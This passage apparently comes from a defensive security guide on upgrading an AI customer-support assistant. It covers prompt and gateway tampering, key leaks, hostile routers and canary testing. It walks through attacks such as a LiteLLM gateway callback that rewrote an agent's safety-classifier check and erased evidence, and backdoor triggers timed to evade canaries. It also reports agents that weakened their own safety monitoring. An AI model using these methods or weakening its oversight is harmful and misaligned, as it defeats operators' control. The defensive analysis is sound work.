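| Ordinary messages blocked | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Hostile messages missed | 2 (10%) | 8 (40%) |

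After the limit is changed, complaints fall by three-quarters while four times as many attacks get through. The company sees the complaints every day but may never learn about the attacks, so anyone who proposes a new limit should have to show its effect on a fixed set of hostile messages as well as on complaints.

Changes to tool permissions can do the most damage. If somebody raises the assistant's refund limit from 50 to 5,000 euros, or removes human confirmation of refunds, a prompt injection that used to be a nuisance becomes a way to steal money. As with the order database, the refund system itself should enforce the limit.

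### Three bad changes at xAI

The system prompt is the easiest of these settings to change because it is ordinary text. In 2025 the AI company xAI had three public incidents with the instructions it gave its chatbot, Grok.

In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed it once users pointed it out, but didn't say how long it had been active. One employee had apparently been able to change the prompt for everybody, and users had found the problem before xAI did. Babuschkin nevertheless saw the episode as evidence that the system was working, because xAI let users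 read its prompts.

The second change came on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as business software. In a statement that VentureBeat published in full, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said its review process had been "circumvented". xAI didn't name the person responsible, explain how they had done it or say when it reversed the edit, though Grok seemed normal again the next day.

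xAI then made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication did let outsiders examine the instructions. Newsday found that they told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

The third incident began less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI released an update to code that helps prepare Grok's instructions. The update restored instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, when xAI disabled the chatbot on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI found the cause by testing the bot with different instructions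 removed. xAI blamed lines that told Grok not to fear offending people, to reply like a human, and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led Grok to match the extremist posts in a thread.

xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt. It didn't explain why its checks had missed the update. It had noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so it apparently spent some hours investigating while the bot kept posting. Restoring the previous day's version first would have shortened the incident, even before anyone knew which lines were to blame.

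Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on 8 July, in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That instruction wasn't among the lines xAI later blamed.

### Unauthorised edits and faulty approved ones

In February and May, someone changed the prompt without the required agreement. If the endpoint accepts only prompts that two approvers have signed, an employee acting alone can't make such a change.

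Permissions would probably not have prevented July's incident, because xAI released the update itself. A second reviewer might well have approved it too, since an instruction to match the tone of a conversation sounds harmless. xAI would have had to test the complete prompt in hostile threads as well as friendly ones to find the fault before release. The support company's new system prompts therefore have to pass the same release tests as a new model.

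Publishing or reviewing the prompt file alone might not have revealed the old instructions in July's incident, because they came in through code. The support company can guard against this by having the server compute a digest of the instructions it actually sends to the model, before it adds details such as the customer's name. If this digest differs from the approved one, the server raises an alert.

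AI agents can make it unclear whether a change was authorised. In October 2026 OpenAI reported cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. As with releases, the support company's agent may propose changes to the settings but not make them.

### One harmful change from permission to alert

During the upgrade, an engineer at the support company needs to adjust the hosted model, and a colleague gives the engineer's account every Bedrock permission to save time. Nobody removes the permissions afterwards, so an intruder who later steals the engineer's session can use them to redirect the Bedrock log.

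An intruder with the `bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` permission can send logs of customers' conversations to a new storage location. The company's own log then receives no new entries.

CloudTrail records the call under the event name `PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, along with the engineer's account, the time, the network address and the requested settings. This log is separate from the one the intruder redirected, so it keeps working.

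A policy could have blocked the call. AWS lets an organisation impose a service control policy on its accounts, and a denial in that policy overrides any permission that somebody grants inside them. This rule reserves changes to the log for one release role:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration",
    "bedrock:DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration"
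  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/settings-release"
    }
  }
}
```

The engineer's excessive permissions no longer matter for these two calls, but the rule has gaps. Service control policies don't apply to the organisation's management account, so the company shouldn't run Bedrock there. The rule also doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the release role or an administrator who detaches the policy.

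To cover those gaps, the alert should fire on every successful use of either call, including by the release role, unless the new settings match an approved change. If the release role were exempt, the alert would miss the intruder most likely to get past the rule. The person on call then looks for a matching change request, reads the requested settings in CloudTrail, and checks what else the same account did around that time, such as listing the guardrails or calling models. Elastic recommends much the same steps for guardrail alerts.

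If the change is unexplained, the person on call restores the log's destination and ends the engineer's sessions. The company also has to treat every conversation since the change as stolen. If the first alert fails, a second can catch the problem by comparing the number of requests the gateway sends to Bedrock with the number the log records. If the gateway has sent 400 in the past hour and the log has recorded none, someone should investigate.

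### Comparing live settings with reviewed files

Policies of this kind work best when people rarely need to change settings by hand. The company can keep every setting in text files, require approval for each edit and have the pipeline apply the approved edits. AWS, for example, lets customers declare an endpoint's capture settings in a template, including the destination and the sampling percentage. A reviewer can then see a changed destination as one altered line.

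The approved files show only what the settings should be. Someone with enough access can change the endpoint directly, and the resulting difference between the files and the live system is called configuration drift. A scheduled program finds drift by comparing the live settings with the files. For data capture, AWS's *DataCaptureConfigSummary* lists the live endpoint's settings, including whether capture is running, what percentage it samples and where the data goes.

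The program shouldn't rely on the endpoint configuration's name alone, because the name is another mutable reference. AWS tells customers not to delete a configuration while an endpoint is using it, but also warns what happens if they do, which suggests that SageMaker doesn't prevent it. An intruder might deploy a malicious configuration, delete it and create a harmless one with the same name, so the program also has to read the endpoint's own report.

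| Setting | What the program compares | Response to an unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data capture | Status, percentage and destination | Restore the approved setting at once |
| Models behind the endpoint | Every production and shadow variant | Restore at once |
| Hosted model's log | Destination | Restore at once |
| Guardrail | Version number and full contents | Restore at once |
| System prompt | Digest of the instructions the model receives | Restore at once |
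| Tool permissions | Allowed tools and spending limits | Restore at once |
| Temperature and rate limits | Current values | Ask the engineer on call |

The comparison program needs only permission to read settings. A separate job restores them, so an intruder who takes over the program can't use it to change the endpoint. Both should run in an account that the endpoint's administrators don't control.

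A scheduled check can miss brief changes. If an intruder turns on capture for ten minutes, an hourly check has a one-in-six chance of running during that time, and an intruder who knows the schedule can avoid it. CloudTrail still logs capture being turned on and off, so the company should also run the comparison whenever CloudTrail records a change to the endpoint. The comparison can catch changes that the CloudTrail alerts weren't written to recognise.

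### Emergency edits

Strict rules about settings tend to break down during an outage. Suppose a new guardrail starts blocking every message that contains the word "refund". The engineer on call loosens the limit in the cloud console, and the assistant works again. The approved file still contains the old limit, so the next routine release brings back the fault. After this happens once or twice, engineers may turn off the comparison program or stop responding to its alerts. An intruder's change to the capture destination is easy to miss among a dozen known differences that nobody has fixed yet.

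The support company can create an emergency role that works for two hours at a time and alerts all three approvers whenever somebody uses it. Banning emergency edits would leave customers without service, and engineers would probably find a way round the ban. Engineers using the role can change guardrail limits, rate limits and the temperature, and restore the previous system prompt. They can't write a new prompt, redirect logs or captured data, add a model or give the assistant more tools. An outage at night rarely requires those changes, and an intruder would want them most.

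Each emergency edit automatically becomes a proposed change to the approved file. Until an approver accepts or rejects it, the comparison program treats the new value as a known exception for that setting and continues to report every other difference. If nobody decides by the end of the next working day, the old value returns while the engineers are still at work. If the exception instead expired after exactly 24 hours, an edit made at 2 a.m. to fix an outage would be undone at 2 a.m. the next day, and the outage would return.

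## Pointing applications at a new endpoint or gateway

The support company's new endpoint is running with approved settings, but the support application still sends its questions to version 1. An engineer switches it over by editing an address, a key and a model name. A wrong address or key can expose customers' messages, or a key whose use costs the company money, to somebody who shouldn't have them. A wrong model name can result in an untested model answering customers.

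### What a base URL controls

A base URL is the first part of the address to which a program sends its model requests. The support application's settings might look like this, with the second line naming a stored key:

```
base_url: https://gateway.support.example/v1
key_name: support-app-gateway
model:    assistant-2
```

To call a model, the application adds a fixed path such as `/chat/completions` to the base URL and puts the API key in the request's `Authorization` header. It also sends the system prompt, the conversation and a list of the available tools. Many servers and gateways accept requests in OpenAI's format, so an engineer can often change provider by editing the base URL, key and model name. An attacker who changes only the base URL, pointing it at a server they control, receives the prompts and the key and writes the answers that customers see.

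Encryption doesn't prevent this. HTTPS stops outsiders from reading the traffic on its way to the address in the settings, but it can't show that the address is the right one. The attacker can also forward each request to the real model and return its answers, so the assistant keeps working normally.

### A settings file that redirected Claude Code

Claude Code reads project settings from `.claude/settings.json`, a file in the project's repository that a whole team can share. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that this file could set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address for all of Claude Code's requests to the model. The flaw, CVE-2026-21852, allowed this attack:

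1. The attacker publishes a useful-looking repository, or proposes a change to an existing one, with the attacker's address in the settings file.
2. A developer downloads the repository and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code reads the settings and asks whether the developer trusts the folder.
4. While the question is still on the screen, Claude Code sends several requests to the attacker's address. They contain file names, recent commit messages and the developer's full API key.

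Even a developer who answered no would already have lost the key. The key could also expose colleagues' work, because Anthropic gives a team's keys access to the same stored files. Anthropic blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers asked Claude to copy one and then downloaded the copy. A thief could also delete the team's files or use up its credit.

Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 28 December by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before contacting any server. Anyone with a copy from before the fix should update it. A developer who trusts a folder without opening its settings file could presumably still have their traffic redirected, so teams should review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code.

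### A correct address that received the wrong key

Two flaws in llm, Simon Willison's command-line program for querying models, could expose a user's OpenAI key without an attacker's involvement. Users can add providers other than OpenAI by entering a base URL and the name of the stored key for that provider. KIberblick's *llm-CLI schickte OpenAI-Key an fremde Endpunkte* (2026) explains how llm could send such a provider the OpenAI key instead.

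The first flaw was triggered when the user misspelled the key's name or forgot to store the key. llm found nothing under that name, so it took the OpenAI key from the environment variable `OPENAI_API_KEY` and sent it to the other provider. The second flaw affected models that the user had set up with `responses: true` and no key name. If the user chose the option `-o chat_completions 1`, llm created an internal copy of the model without the instruction not to use an OpenAI key.

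Neither flaw produced a warning about the key. A provider that checked keys would presumably have refused the request, and the user might have corrected the spelling without realising that the provider's server had already received the OpenAI key. The user can't tell whether that server logs keys, so KIberblick recommends replacing any key that llm might have sent. Willison (2026) credits Daniel de Araujo with reporting both flaws, which were found in an AI-assisted review that compared the program's documentation with its code.

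| | CVE-2026-21852 | The llm flaws |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The right key went to the wrong address | The wrong key went to the right address |
| Who chose the address | An attacker | The user |
| Affected versions | Claude Code before the fix of 28 December 2025 | 0.6 to 0.37.1 for the missing key; 0.32a2 to 0.37.1 for the chat option |
| Fix | Claude Code sends nothing before the user confirms trust | Version 0.37.2, of 11 November 2026, which stops with an error if the named key is missing |
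| Would a list of permitted addresses have helped? | Yes | No, because the provider would have been on the list |

The owner of a key sent to the wrong endpoint has to revoke it, even if the endpoint belongs to an honest provider, who may never notice the key. If an attacker receives the key, they will probably try it at once, so someone also has to find out what they did with it.

### Gateways that take an address from the caller

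Some gateways let the caller supply the base URL. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes attackers who gave an address to the function that tests whether a provider works. If the gateway attaches a stored key to the test request, whoever runs that address gets the key. The call went through on gateways that had no master key or still used the example key `sk-1234`. Sixteen other requests were meant to make the gateway contact the internal address where cloud machines get their credentials.

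Corgea describes a similar flaw in Crawl4AI, a web crawler that can call language models. The fixed version ignores any base URL in a request and determines the address from the provider's name. The support company's gateway should likewise let callers choose a model from a list but not supply an address.

### What a compromised gateway can change

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a gateway necessarily holds the full text of every prompt, answer and tool call while it handles a request. Its operator, or an intruder, can therefore copy conversations, substitute a cheaper model or rewrite answers. Altered tool calls are especially dangerous because the application acts on them. For example, the gateway could replace a call that looks up an order with one that issues a refund. An intruder in the gateway can write such a call directly, without needing prompt injection to make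 the model produce it.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, published in June 2026, showed how an ordinary user could gain this position:

1. The user creates a gateway key and gives it a wildcard that covers every function of the gateway. LiteLLM saved the wildcard without comparing it with the user's role (CVE-2026-47101).
2. The user changes their own role to administrator (CVE-2026-47102).
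3. The user installs a custom guardrail, which administrators can write in Python. LiteLLM's limits on this code didn't work, so it could run any command on the server (CVE-2026-40217).
4. The user registers a callback, a function that LiteLLM runs on every request and answer. Callbacks come from a configuration file and don't appear on the administration pages.

In the demonstration, a developer using Claude Code through the gateway typed only "hello". The callback replaced the model's answer with a tool call that gave the attacker remote control of the developer's computer. Claude Code was in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action is safe. That check went through the same gateway, so the callback altered it too. The callback then removed the evidence from the next request to the model.

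LiteLLM 1.83.14-stable, released on 25 April 2026, was the first version to fix all three flaws. It stops ordinary users from using them to take over the server, but an administrator can still take it over. In version 1.88.0, for example, administrators could register tools that run commands on the server. The support company should therefore give the gateway's administrator role only to people it would trust with the whole server.

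Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the company's decoy servers recorded the first attempts to exploit the guardrail flaw within days of its disclosure on 10 April. The full fix did not reach a stable release until 22 April, although an earlier patch had already ensured that only administrators could exploit the flaw. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports later attacks on Wiz's decoys, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining.

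### Whether an agent can detect the tampering

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) put a hostile gateway between models and four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The gateway inserted one malicious tool call into each run. Testing 400 different calls on three real programming tasks gave 1,200 runs for each set-up. The crudest method replaced the model's whole answer. Others added a call to the genuine answer, rewrote the explanation to match, or generated a new answer around the malicious call.

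The agents blocked none of the malicious calls in any built-in mode tested. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it relies on instructions to the model, which have no effect if the gateway writes the response instead. Automatic reviews failed because the review requests also passed through the hostile gateway, as in Obsidian Security's demonstration. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so it doesn't show how often a developer would notice a malicious call.

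Two extra checks on Claude Code helped somewhat. A list of permitted internet domains and software packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. A second model, which the researchers reached without the gateway, blocked 39% to 64%. Both also stopped legitimate work. With the list, 30% to 44% of all blocked calls were harmless.

The tampering had little effect on whether the agents finished their tasks. With the crudest method, success rates fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer who only checked that the program worked would often have missed the attack.

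The support assistant is easier to protect than a coding agent because it needs only a few tools. The order database can check who is logged in, and the refund system can enforce its own limit, whatever the gateway returns. These checks work only if the customer's identity comes from the application's login system rather than from the model's answer.

### What tests of third-party routers found

Some companies use a gateway run by an outside firm, often called a router or relay, because it is cheaper or offers models they can't otherwise buy. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into answers. Two routers used triggers to avoid detection, so a short test could miss them. Seventeen routers used Amazon credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency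 from a wallet whose key had passed through it.

An honest router can also expose its customers if it buys access from a dishonest one or uses leaked keys. The researchers set up poorly protected decoys, and other people soon sent traffic through them. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens and received 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran without asking anyone to approve its actions.

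In November, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported a more reassuring result in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 relays and found no confirmed injection in 3,332 answers. The two studies are consistent. If 9 in 428 routers inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose relays that accepted cards or PayPal and had English websites. They sent only single, harmless requests, so they would have missed an attack that waits for a credential or a long agent session.

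They did find other problems. Four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden in the first round of tests, but none did so in the second. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This is only weak evidence that price predicts quality, because chance could produce such a gap about 7% of the time.

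A relay may also sell one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports on a service that advertised GPT-5 but returned answers matching the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. If this happened to the support company, its release tests would no longer apply to the model answering its customers.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) notes that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs its tool calls. A signature would let an application detect a changed call, even one that arrived through an untrusted router. Until providers sign their calls, the support company should connect its own gateway directly to the hosted model's provider.

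### AI agents that hunt for gateway keys

A company that runs its own gateway is responsible for the keys inside it. On 13 November 2026, Amazon described a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to collect such keys. From 3 October to 5 November, some of Amazon's decoy servers posed as model endpoints, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026). The attackers' agents began using the decoys to get model answers, so they sent Amazon their system prompts, tool histories and notes, just as a redirected application would send its own to whoever runs the new endpoint.

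The records covered hundreds of targets. The agents looked for exposed gateways such as LiteLLM and One API, and for application builders such as Dify. They searched for unfinished installations, default administrator passwords, management pages without a login, and keys left in public files. When they found a provider's key, they tested it and added it to a shared pool of stolen keys, which paid for the models that searched for more.

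The attackers used ARTEX, the system behind the malicious Hugging Face models that JFrog found in November. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* cautions that Amazon's evidence comes from decoys, not victims' own investigations. That evidence is good for understanding the attackers' methods, but the number of targets doesn't show how many companies lost keys.

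Other decoys show that thieves can try stolen credentials faster than a person on call can revoke them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who stole 53 sets of planted Amazon credentials over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, someone tried to use them on Bedrock's cheapest model. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent in a separate Amazon test also tried stolen credentials within ten seconds.

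### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode's Console service stores a team's provider keys and uses them on the team's behalf, so developers never see them. On 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old Console system that OpenCode was shutting down. Poireault (2026) reports in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and may have exposed their keys. OpenCode linked the breach to a large-scale distillation attack, which uses a model's answers to train another model.

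OpenCode could delete its own copies of the keys, but not the intruder's. A key works from anywhere until the provider invalidates it, usually when the customer revokes it in the provider's control panel. OpenCode notified the providers, but each affected team still had to identify every key it had ever stored in Console, including those colleagues had added.

The security company Safeguard advised customers to create new keys before revoking the old ones. This avoids an interruption but leaves the thief with a working key in the meantime. The support company can revoke the old keys first, because its own server will still answer customers while the hosted model is unavailable.

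The company could create the same weakness during its upgrade. If it moves to a new gateway but leaves the old one running, the old one will still hold working keys that nobody is monitoring. Once the last application has moved, an engineer should revoke those keys and then delete the old gateway's database and backups.

### Which models a key may use

A gateway's access rules determine which models an application can call with its key. A rule can name individual models or use a wildcard such as `anthropic/*`, which covers every Anthropic model. With a wildcard, nobody has to edit the rule during an upgrade, but applications also get access to new models that nobody at the company has reviewed. A new model might cost more or follow injected instructions more readily, and anyone who stole the application's key could choose it.

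The models a wildcard covers depend on a list that keeps changing. In LiteLLM's failure of February 2026, a reload added claude-sonnet-4-6 to the gateway's price list but didn't rebuild the separate list of models that `anthropic/*` covered, so keys with that wildcard couldn't use the new model. Wildcards for other providers had the same fault.

This mistake blocked a model that the rule should have allowed. If the software had worked as intended, every key with the wildcard would have gained access to the new model at the reload. Comparing live settings with approved files wouldn't have flagged the change, because the rule's text would have stayed the same.

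The support application's key should therefore name version 2 and the one approved hosted model. The hosted model's name should identify a fixed version if the provider offers one. Engineers who want to try new models can use a separate key with a wildcard, a low spending limit and no access to customers' data.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong address or a stolen key

The pipeline should reject application settings if their base URL isn't on a list of permitted destinations. It has to compare the whole host name, because an attacker can register a name that differs by one character. The application should not follow redirects to other hosts. It should accept only a certificate that the company issued for its gateway, so that someone who tampers with the company's DNS records can't impersonate the gateway without its private key.

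Network limits still work if an engineer or a faulty program uses the wrong address. The support application needs to reach only the gateway, the order database and a few internal services. The gateway needs to reach the inference server, its own database and the hosted model's provider. A firewall can block everything else, including the internal address that supplies cloud credentials. Developers' computers need wider access, so this protection is weaker there.

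Each endpoint should have its own key, and the company should store the key and address as one record so an engineer can't change the address and accidentally keep the old key. If a key is missing, the program must stop instead of trying another key. The company can test this before the switch by removing the key from a test copy of the application and confirming that it sends no request.

Keeping the real key out of the program is safer still. In November, Willison released sandboxes for coding agents with a list of permitted hosts and a proxy that supplies credentials on the agent's behalf. If such a proxy adds each key only to requests for the host it belongs to, a redirected program has no real key to leak. The company then has to protect the proxy as another store of keys.

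A spending cap limits the loss if a thief gets a key. Suppose the hosted model normally costs €40 a day and a thief can spend €50 a minute. If someone revokes the key after 90 minutes, the theft costs €4,500. A hard limit of €80 a day would stop it in under two minutes. The company has to set the cap with the provider because a thief with the provider's key can bypass the gateway. An alert isn't enough because spending continues until somebody responds.

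A gateway's own cap can also fail if the gateway's prices are out of date. In January 2026 a malformed entry made LiteLLM fall back to an old price list, and some users' gateways stopped tracking the cost of newer models. When there is a cap, a thief can also shut off the hosted model by using up the day's allowance, so the support application's key shouldn't share an allowance with any other program.

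Developers' tools should prompt the developer to confirm trust in a project before applying its settings, and show any address those settings would change. Developers should open an unfamiliar repository only on an isolated machine without company keys until they have read its settings. Even in a trusted project, they should use a personal key with a low cap, never the key the gateway uses to serve customers.

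## Moving traffic, watching for unexpected changes and rolling back

The support application can now reach both versions through the gateway, and the company has to decide how quickly to move customers to version 2. A gradual move limits how many customers a fault can affect. But while both versions are running, an attacker can choose between them, and the hosted model behind the gateway may change at any time.

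### Shadow testing, canary release and full cutover

In shadow testing, the gateway sends a request to version 1 and a copy to version 2. Customers see only version 1's answers, and the company compares them with version 2's. Version 2 may look up real orders, but the company has to replace version 2's refund tool with one that only records the call. Otherwise, a customer could get two refunds. The copies contain customers' messages, so they need the same protection as the originals.

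Shadow testing works better for single answers than for whole conversations. Customers reply to version 1's answers, so from the second message on, version 2 receives a conversation it took no part in. To see how people respond to version 2, the company needs a canary release, in which version 2 answers a small share of customers. The gateway assigns each customer, rather than each request, to a version so that no conversation switches between versions. After a full cutover, version 2 answers everyone.

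If the assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, the company might plan the move like this:

| Stage | What version 2 answers | Requests it receives | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow test, 1 day | Nothing; it gets copies of 20% of requests | 2,000 | A tool call that nobody can explain |
| Canary, 4 days | 5% of requests | 2,000 | The same, or errors, costs or refunds above a set limit |
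| Wider release, 2 days | 25% of requests | 5,000 | The same |
| Full cutover | All requests | 10,000 a day | The same |

A canary is good at finding frequent faults. Suppose version 1 calls the refund tool in 1% of requests. If version 2 behaves the same way, it should call the tool about 20 times in 2,000 requests, and chance alone would produce 35 or more calls in fewer than 1 in 500 canaries. An alert at 35 calls would therefore rarely be a false alarm.

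Rare triggers are much harder to find. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one request out of 10,000, the chance that it occurs at least once during the canary is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

so the canary will probably end before version 2 has received the trigger at all. For a 95% chance, version 2 would have to answer about 30,000 requests, which takes 60 days at the canary's rate. Even then, the company might not notice the bad answer. After the full cutover, the trigger would occur about once a day, so the company should keep the canary's alerts running permanently. If the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker knows, ordinary traffic won't contain it, and the attacker can wait until the canary is over.

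### How a small routing error grew at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described a fault that the company's canary groups and other checks had missed. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming feature that let the model read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

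The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent to the same one again. Some users were therefore affected much more than the average user. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Google's by 16 September. The support company's canary is also sticky, so the company should check results for each customer as well as the overall average.

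Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and two unrelated bugs that appeared in late August caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic had no clear way to connect users' complaints to particular changes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

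Such a fault is hard to find by measuring quality. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 80% when requests go to the wrong server. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall score by only 0.08 percentage points. By the formula from the release tests, an evaluation would need about 2.2 million questions before the change and the same number after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 16% of requests were misrouted, it would need about 5,900 each time.

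Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run quality checks continuously on its production systems. The support company can also check the routing directly by having its gateway record which server, model digest and settings produced each answer, and raise an alert when a request reaches a combination that nobody approved. A single misrouted request would then reveal the fault, whether an engineer or an intruder had changed the routing.

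### Attackers who pick the weaker version

Some gateways use an LLM router, a program that reads each question and chooses a model to answer it, usually to save money on easy questions. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes three attacks in which a user adds text to a question to change that choice. One makes the router choose an expensive model for a simple question. Another sends a difficult question to a weak model, so the answer gets worse. The third sends a harmful request to a less secure model, which may comply where a stronger one would refuse.

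The evidence is better for the first attack than for the other two. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) found that added text was highly successful at moving questions from a weak model to a strong one. In tests where the attacker didn't know how the router worked, an average of 1.2% of questions moved the other way. But this was a side effect of an attack designed to reach the stronger model, so it is weak evidence of how well a deliberate downgrade would work.

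The support company's canary assigns customers at random, so the wording of a question can't change which version answers it. But an attacker can open more accounts. With 5% of customers in the canary, an attacker with 59 accounts has a 95% chance of reaching version 2 from at least one of them. The attacker can then try each attack on both versions and use whichever is weaker against it. The gateway also sends overflow to the hosted model, so an attacker could flood the company's own server to get answers from the hosted model.

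Every model that can answer customers has to pass the same security tests, including one that handles only overflow. The gateway should calculate each customer's model version from the account number and a secret key. If it relied on a browser cookie or a field in the request, users could edit that value to choose their version. After the cutover, the gateway should stop accepting requests for version 1, even though the company keeps a copy of it.

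### What two versions can reveal about training data

Someone who can query two versions of a model may learn about the data that its developer added or removed between them. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) defined such an attacker, who tries to recover the text used for the update.

The opposite case arises when a developer removes data, for example because a patient asks for their records to be deleted. The most thorough method is to retrain the model without those records, which is called exact unlearning. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that this can make a leak worse if an attacker still has access to the old model. The attacker knows the beginning of a removed passage and calculates a score for each possible next word:

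score = log(new probability) + w × [log(old probability) − log(new probability)]

where w sets how much weight the difference between the models receives. Suppose that the old model gives "asthma" a probability of 40% and "diabetes" 50%, while the new model gives them 10% and 60%. The old model alone would choose "diabetes". But "asthma" became much less likely after the removal, so with w = 2 it gets the higher score. The attack considers only words that the old model found reasonably likely, because otherwise the formula can produce nonsense.

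On one benchmark, the old Phi-1.5 model alone reproduced the second half of 10.1% of the removed passages exactly. Using the old and new models together raised this to 22.4%. For Llama2-7B, the figure rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B are small models from 2023 that were trained specifically on the benchmark's data, so these results don't show how much a current large model would leak. The attack also needs token probabilities from both the old and new models, which many hosted services don't return.

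Version 1 and version 2 are open-weight, so anyone can compare them and the support company can't prevent it. The company creates a risk of its own if it trains an adapter on customers' conversations. It should then avoid giving users token probabilities and take the old adapter out of service quickly. If a customer asks the company to delete their data, the saved copy of the old adapter may still contain traces of it, and restoring that copy would put those traces back into service.

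### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

A customer of a hosted model can't compute a digest of its weights, but can compare its answers with earlier ones. Because the same prompt can produce different answers every time, the customer has to compare two collections of answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test:

1. The customer chooses about 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from a trusted source. For an open-weight model, this can be a copy of the published weights. For a closed model, it has to be the same endpoint at an earlier date.
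2. The customer collects ten more answers to each prompt from the endpoint under test.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
4. It calculates a distance between the collections: average similarity within the first + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them.

If both collections come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. For instance, if answers match at 12 positions on average within each collection but only 9 between them, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the program repeatedly shuffles the answers between the collections and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a distance that large, the customer can conclude that the models differ, with a false-alarm risk of about 1%.

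Gao and colleagues applied the test in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI. A failure doesn't prove that a provider cheated, because the provider may have compressed the model or used different sampling settings. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that could change the answers.

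In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected changes much less often when the only difference was a mild reduction in numerical precision. Each check also needs hundreds of answers, so frequent checks are expensive.

### Cheaper checks from 2025 and 2026

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test that uses them to detect model changes. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares averages over several requests.

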